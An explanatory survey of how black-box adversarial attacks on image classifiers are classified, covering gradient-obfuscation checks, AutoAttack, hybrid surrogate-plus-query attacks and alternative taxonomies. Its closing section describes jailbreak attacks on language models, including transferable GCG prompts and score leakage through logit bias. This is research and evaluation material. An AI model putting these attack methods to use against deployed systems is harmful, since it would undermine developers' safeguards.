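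The check works because an attacker with white-box access can also run any black-box attack. White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, and if they do worse, the gradients are probably unreliable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as one of five signs of obfuscated gradients. The other four are that single-step attacks outperform iterative ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, attacks sometimes fail even with no limit on the size of the change, and raising that limit doesn't increase the success rate.

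"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. White-box attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and one partly. If a defence included a non-differentiable step, for example, the attack ran that step normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

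A defence can pass such checks and still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the five signs don't cover every case of hidden gradients. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

### Restricted attacks in current evaluations

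Carlini and colleagues advise testers to design white-box attacks for the particular defence, and to add at least one gradient-free attack, one label-only attack and one transfer attack. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy, automates part of this but includes no label-only or transfer attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it as three gradient-based attacks plus Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

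AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One of its gradient attacks uses a loss that doesn't flatten when distillation enlarges the logits. The loss divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph, this ratio is 1.03/2.64, or 0.39, and multiplying every logit by 20 leaves it unchanged.

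Square Attack is usually weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected when a model's gradients are useful. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 53.10% accuracy against Square Attack and 44.28% against the strongest gradient attack. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, describes an exception in which Square Attack lowered one model's robust accuracy by more than 10 points beyond what the gradient attacks had achieved. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced that model's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

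Label-only attacks can also reveal hidden gradients. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports signs of them in two earlier defences. Square Attack was stronger than AutoAttack's white-box attacks on one of them, and the label-only RayS was stronger on the other.

These checks can fail on randomised defences. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) studied networks with an added front end that hides their gradients. Square Attack could be effective against one such network, but not against an ensemble that chose among several at random. AutoAttack's version for randomised models contains only gradient attacks, and one such ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the resistance to hidden gradients. For randomised defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend averaging over the randomness and checking that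 attacks succeed once the random choices are fixed.

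## Whether the classes are well drawn

The names "score-based" and "decision-based" describe what the target returns to the attacker, but "transfer-based" describes how the attacker works. As a result, some attacks fit two classes, and some attacks that differ in important ways fall into the same class.

### Access and method

The attack by Papernot and colleagues is the clearest example of overlap between the classes. Their attacker sees only the target's labels, as in a decision-based attack, but makes the adversarial examples on a surrogate model, as in a transfer-based attack.

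Brendel and colleagues tried to define each class by the information its attacks use, and described transfer attacks as needing the target's training data. Papernot's attack doesn't need that data, so when Brendel and colleagues called it a variant of the transfer attack, they were classifying it by its method rather than by the information it uses.

Classifying attacks by method makes it easy to forget what the attacker could see. Papernot and colleagues write that their attacker had neither the target model's scores nor any of its training data. Yet NIST writes that they trained their surrogate with "score-based queries", and Mahmood and Rathbun write that the attacker had part of the original training data.

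An attacker can also train a surrogate on the target's scores. *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) describes two versions of one attack, one for targets that return probabilities and one for targets that return only labels. The table sorts examples separately by method and by access.

| | No answers before the final attempt | Labels | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker works on a surrogate | Liu and colleagues' images for Clarifai | Papernot's attack | The probability version of the generative attack |
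| Attacker works on the target | Blind changes | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | ZOO, Square Attack |
| Attacker does both | Impossible | Random walks that follow a surrogate's gradients | Most hybrid attacks |

"Transfer-based" covers the whole top row, "decision-based" and "score-based" each cover one cell in the middle row, and the bottom row has no name of its own.

The classes also don't distinguish attacks by how they use the model's answers. ZOO and HopSkipJump both estimate gradients, ZOO from scores and HopSkipJump from labels, while Square Attack uses random search with scores and RayS uses it with labels. According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimation works better for finding the smallest change to an image, and attacks without gradients tend to work better under a fixed limit on the change, especially an L-infinity limit. For some purposes, ZOO therefore has more in common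 with HopSkipJump than with Square Attack.

### What the short scheme is good for

The best argument for the three classes is that they are easy to remember and use. A tester who knows what a service returns can quickly see which attacks to try. If it returns only a label, the tester can skip ZOO, which needs scores, and run a decision-based attack and a transfer-based attack. If it returns every score, all three classes apply. If outsiders can't query it at all, only transfer-based attacks are possible.

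Defining the classes by a mix of access and method also makes some sense for a defender, because the classes call for different defences. Hiding the scores, for example, stops ZOO but does not stop the Boundary Attack or an attack crafted on a downloaded network.

The three classes are less useful if a tester treats them as separate attackers. An attacker with access to scores can also download a surrogate model, and a service that resists score-based and transfer-based attacks separately may not resist them combined.

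### The ordering of access

Some kinds of access include others. An attacker who receives every score can find the top label by picking the largest, so any label-only attack also works on a target that returns scores. Let s be the highest success rate that any attack could reach with a given kind of access. If the images, size limit, query budget and attacker's own data stay the same, then

s(no answers) ≤ s(top label) ≤ s(top label and its score) ≤ s(top k labels and scores) ≤ s(all scores) ≤ s(white-box)

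An attacker with more information can ignore the extra part, so the best possible score-based attack can never be worse than the best label-only one.

This applies only to the best possible attacks, and the known attacks may not be the best possible. A particular score-based attack can perform worse than a particular label-only one, in which case the attacker should use the label-only attack and ignore the scores.

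Some pairs of access types can't be ranked by how much they reveal, because neither output can be worked out from the other. Suppose one service returns "cat, dog, fox" for the cat photograph, in order but without scores, and another returns only "cat, 0.70". An attacker who wants the label "fox" could see fox overtake dog only on the first service, and could see the cat score fall to 0.69 only on the second.

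The same problem arises when attackers have different data. An attacker who has the target's training images but can't query it can train a good surrogate, while one who has no images of their own but can get unlimited labels from the target can run the Boundary Attack from random noise. Neither can run the other's attack, so transfer attacks have no fixed place in the ordering.

Where the ordering does hold, adding scores can improve a label-only attack. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this with CGBA, the label-only attack that searches along a semicircle. It keeps that search but uses scores to find a better starting point on the boundary and to estimate the boundary's direction more accurately. Reza and colleagues say that score-based research had largely neglected the geometry of the boundary, although label-only attacks had used it for years.

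The "top-K" in their title refers to the attacker's goal of replacing all of the target's K most likely labels, not to top-k access. The attack needs the probability of every class.

### Four questions instead of three classes

Suya and colleagues proposed a replacement in 2023, based on 164 attacks on image classifiers. They described attack methods separately and sorted the attacks by four questions about the attacker:

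- Can the attacker query the target before the final attempt?
- If so, does the target return only a label, the scores of its top k classes, or every score?
- How closely does the attacker's data match the target's training data? It may overlap completely, partly or not at all, in its images or its labels.
- Does the attacker have enough data to train a useful model?

The table shows the resulting combinations. "Yes" means that Suya and colleagues found published attacks, and a dash means that they found none.

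| Overlap with the target's data | Amount of data | No queries | Top label | Top k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Too little | Yes | Yes | One attack | Yes |
| None | Enough | – | – | – | – |
| Partial | Too little | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Partial | Enough | – | – | – | – |
| Complete | Too little | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Complete | Enough | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

Half of the 24 combinations are empty, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that doesn't fully match the target's. Suya and colleagues think this kind of data access may be the most relevant in practice. Someone attacking a medical classifier, for example, can easily download ImageNet but probably can't get the hospital's scans.

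The top-k column is almost empty too, although many commercial services return top-k scores. In the first row, Suya and colleagues cite 22 works on label-only attacks and 27 on attacks that use every score, but only one on top-k access, the partial-information attack by Ilyas and colleagues. The three-class scheme may have contributed to this, since it has no separate name for top-k access.

Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to test whether existing methods would fill the gap. Untargeted attacks need no special design, because the correct label ranks first until the attack succeeds, so its score is always visible. For targeted attacks, they started from an image of the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and used Square Attack's random squares to move it towards the original.

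Ilyas's fixed rule for when to move closer to the original didn't work with the squares. Suya and colleagues replaced it with a threshold that halves after ten failed attempts in a row.

This attack beat Ilyas's but lost to the label-only SignFlip at most query budgets. Yet Suya and colleagues report that it succeeds over 30% of the time, apparently with 10,000 queries, compared with 20% for the best label-only attack. They conclude that good attacks for one kind of access don't automatically lead to good attacks for another, and that researchers should also test new attacks against older ones that need less information.

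Suya and colleagues' scheme handles Papernot's attack better than the three classes do. It puts the attack in the same top-label column as the Boundary Attack but separates the two by the attacker's data. Suya and colleagues say that the data for Papernot's attack overlaps completely with the target's, which is fair for seed images from the standard digit collection. But the surrogate that started from digits drawn on a trackpad seems to belong under partial overlap, in a cell that the table shows as empty.

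Suya and colleagues also set no threshold for "enough" data, and they put attackers with no data at all under "no overlap" for convenience. An attacker who downloads a trained network also counts as having no data, but the overlap then depends on the network's training data. The table omits the query budget, the size limit and knowledge of the target's preprocessing, though each can change a result greatly. Suya and colleagues also return to the older usage by treating "transfer attacks" as another name for attacks without queries, which would exclude Papernot's attack.

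### Hybrid attacks

A hybrid attack uses both a surrogate and repeated queries to the target. Suya, Chi and colleagues, in their 2019 work on *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, used this procedure:

1. Make an adversarial example on a group of local models.
2. Submit it to the target. If it works, stop.
3. If it fails, use it as the starting image for a score-based attack.
4. Add the images and answers from that attack to the local models' training data, then go on to the next photograph.

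Suppose the attacker wants the target model to label the cat photograph "fox". The local models classify the altered photograph as a fox, but the target gives it scores of 0.50 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.30 for fox. The transfer attack has failed, but it has raised the fox score from 0.05 to 0.30, so a score-based attack that starts from this image needs to raise that score less.

Suya, Chi and colleagues tested three possible benefits of combining the methods and found that failed transfer examples made better starting points than the original images. Against MNIST and CIFAR-10 models with no special defence, the hybrid attack needed over 75% fewer queries on average than the best score-based attacks they tested. In the ImageNet test where only 3.4% of targeted examples transferred, the hybrid attack succeeded on nearly all the images.

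Retraining the local models on the target's answers was not generally useful. The local models' gradients did not help guide the search either, because they were almost perpendicular to the target's. Other researchers had more success with P-RGF, which combines a surrogate's gradient with random directions to estimate the target's gradient. Zheng and colleagues list it among the attacks that need fewer queries and smaller changes.

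Suya, Chi and colleagues expected their method to also help label-only attackers, but did not test this. The method would need some changes, because attacks like the Boundary Attack have to start from an image that the model already mislabels, and the model doesn't mislabel a failed transfer example.

The 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues shows how much a surrogate can matter when researchers compare attacks. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates to choose its search directions, showed that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, but Square Attack had no surrogates in that comparison. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way. They first tried a transfer attack on each image, then ran Square Attack on the images where the transfer failed.

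| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid of transfer and Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The hybrid needed about a twentieth as many queries as Square Attack alone. Most of the saving probably came from images that transferred at once. If each image that failed to transfer still took 2,317 queries, an average of 117 means only about 5% failed. An attacker whose surrogates resembled the target less would therefore save less. The result still undermines the case for ODS-RGF, which had the same surrogates and used over ten times as many queries.

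All three attacks use the target's scores, so they could all be classed as score-based under the original scheme, but this would hide the difference between them that matters most in this comparison.

### What later researchers did with the scheme

Later researchers mostly kept the three names but disagreed about how to arrange them. In 2021, Mahmood and Rathbun listed transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks side by side, and defined a decision-based attack as one that needs no scores and uses no surrogate. This puts Papernot's attack in the transfer class, but it adds a rule about method to a class named after access. They also added a "non-traditional" class for attacks that don't limit the change by the L2 or L-infinity norm, such as recolouring an image or covering part of it with a patch. This class adds a third criterion, the type of change, and can overlap with the score-based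 and decision-based classes, since an attacker could need scores or only labels to place a patch.

Zheng and colleagues classify the 59 attacks in *BlackboxBench* at two levels. They first separate 29 query-based attacks from 30 transfer-based ones, then divide the query-based attacks into score-based and decision-based. This keeps access and method apart more clearly, but still leaves no place for hybrids. They put attacks that use both scores and a surrogate in the score-based class, including MCG, which they rank first there. An attacker without a suitable surrogate can't use that result to choose an attack.

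They also mention a survey that reserves "black-box" for query-based attacks and puts transfer in a separate category. NIST's 2025 taxonomy comes close to this, naming score-based and decision-based attacks as the two main classes of black-box evasion and describing transfer in the next section as "another method" for attackers with restricted access. This largely meets the objection about mixing access and method, since both black-box classes now describe what the target returns. But NIST doesn't say where to put an attack that combines a surrogate with queries.

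Papers on image classifiers still regularly used the original names in 2026. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* both list the three classes side by side. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* uses the two-level version, as Reza and colleagues did in 2025. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) says that black-box methods can be "coarsely divided" into the three classes. It also defines a black-box attacker as one with only query access, although an attacker with a downloaded surrogate may need no queries before the final attempt.

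### Language models

Researchers who study attacks on language models have mostly dropped the three classes. Many of these attacks are jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce output that its developer tried to prevent. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble an original input, and the model answers in text, so there is often no single label for the attacker to change.

Research on language models keeps the distinction between scores and final answers but uses other names for it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls an attack black-box if the attacker sees only the model's replies, and gray-box if the attacker also sees the log-probabilities of its tokens. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, use the same division in a survey of 272 studies. For image classifiers, Chen and colleagues had called access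 to every score "black-box", and "gray-box" usually referred to knowledge of the training data or architecture. A reader of both literatures could easily misjudge how much an attacker knows.

NIST also leaves "score-based" and "decision-based" out of its chapter on generative AI. Instead, it describes query access by how much the attacker can control the output, such as with a logit bias, and how much the service returns, such as whether it includes log-probabilities. Describing control separately is useful because a logit bias can reveal scores that a service doesn't return, as the attack on OpenAI's models showed.

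Transfer is harder to classify. GCG, a well-known jailbreak method, needs a model's gradients, but prompts made with it on one model can work on another. *One Leak Away* (2025) defines access by what the attacker can do with the target, and lists GCG as white-box. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests GCG prompts made on other models against targets whose internals the attacker can't see, and calls these prompts "white-box transferable". Both descriptions are accurate, because an attacker can run GCG on the target itself or on a surrogate. *BlackboxBench* deals with the same problem for images by counting white-box methods as black-box if researchers tested them on a model they treated as hidden.

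*One Leak Away* also uses the older term "no-box" for attackers who can't query the target. It adds a case in which the attacker has a public model and the target is a private, fine-tuned version of it. In Suya and colleagues' terms, this attacker has no queries but an unusually good surrogate. Under the original scheme, this attack would count as transfer-based, as would one that used an unrelated model as the surrogate.

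Hong, Wu and colleagues first record the attacker's access, then give the attack every method label that applies instead of forcing it into one class. Their black-box methods include gradient estimation and surrogate models, so an attack that uses a surrogate as well as queries can carry both labels.
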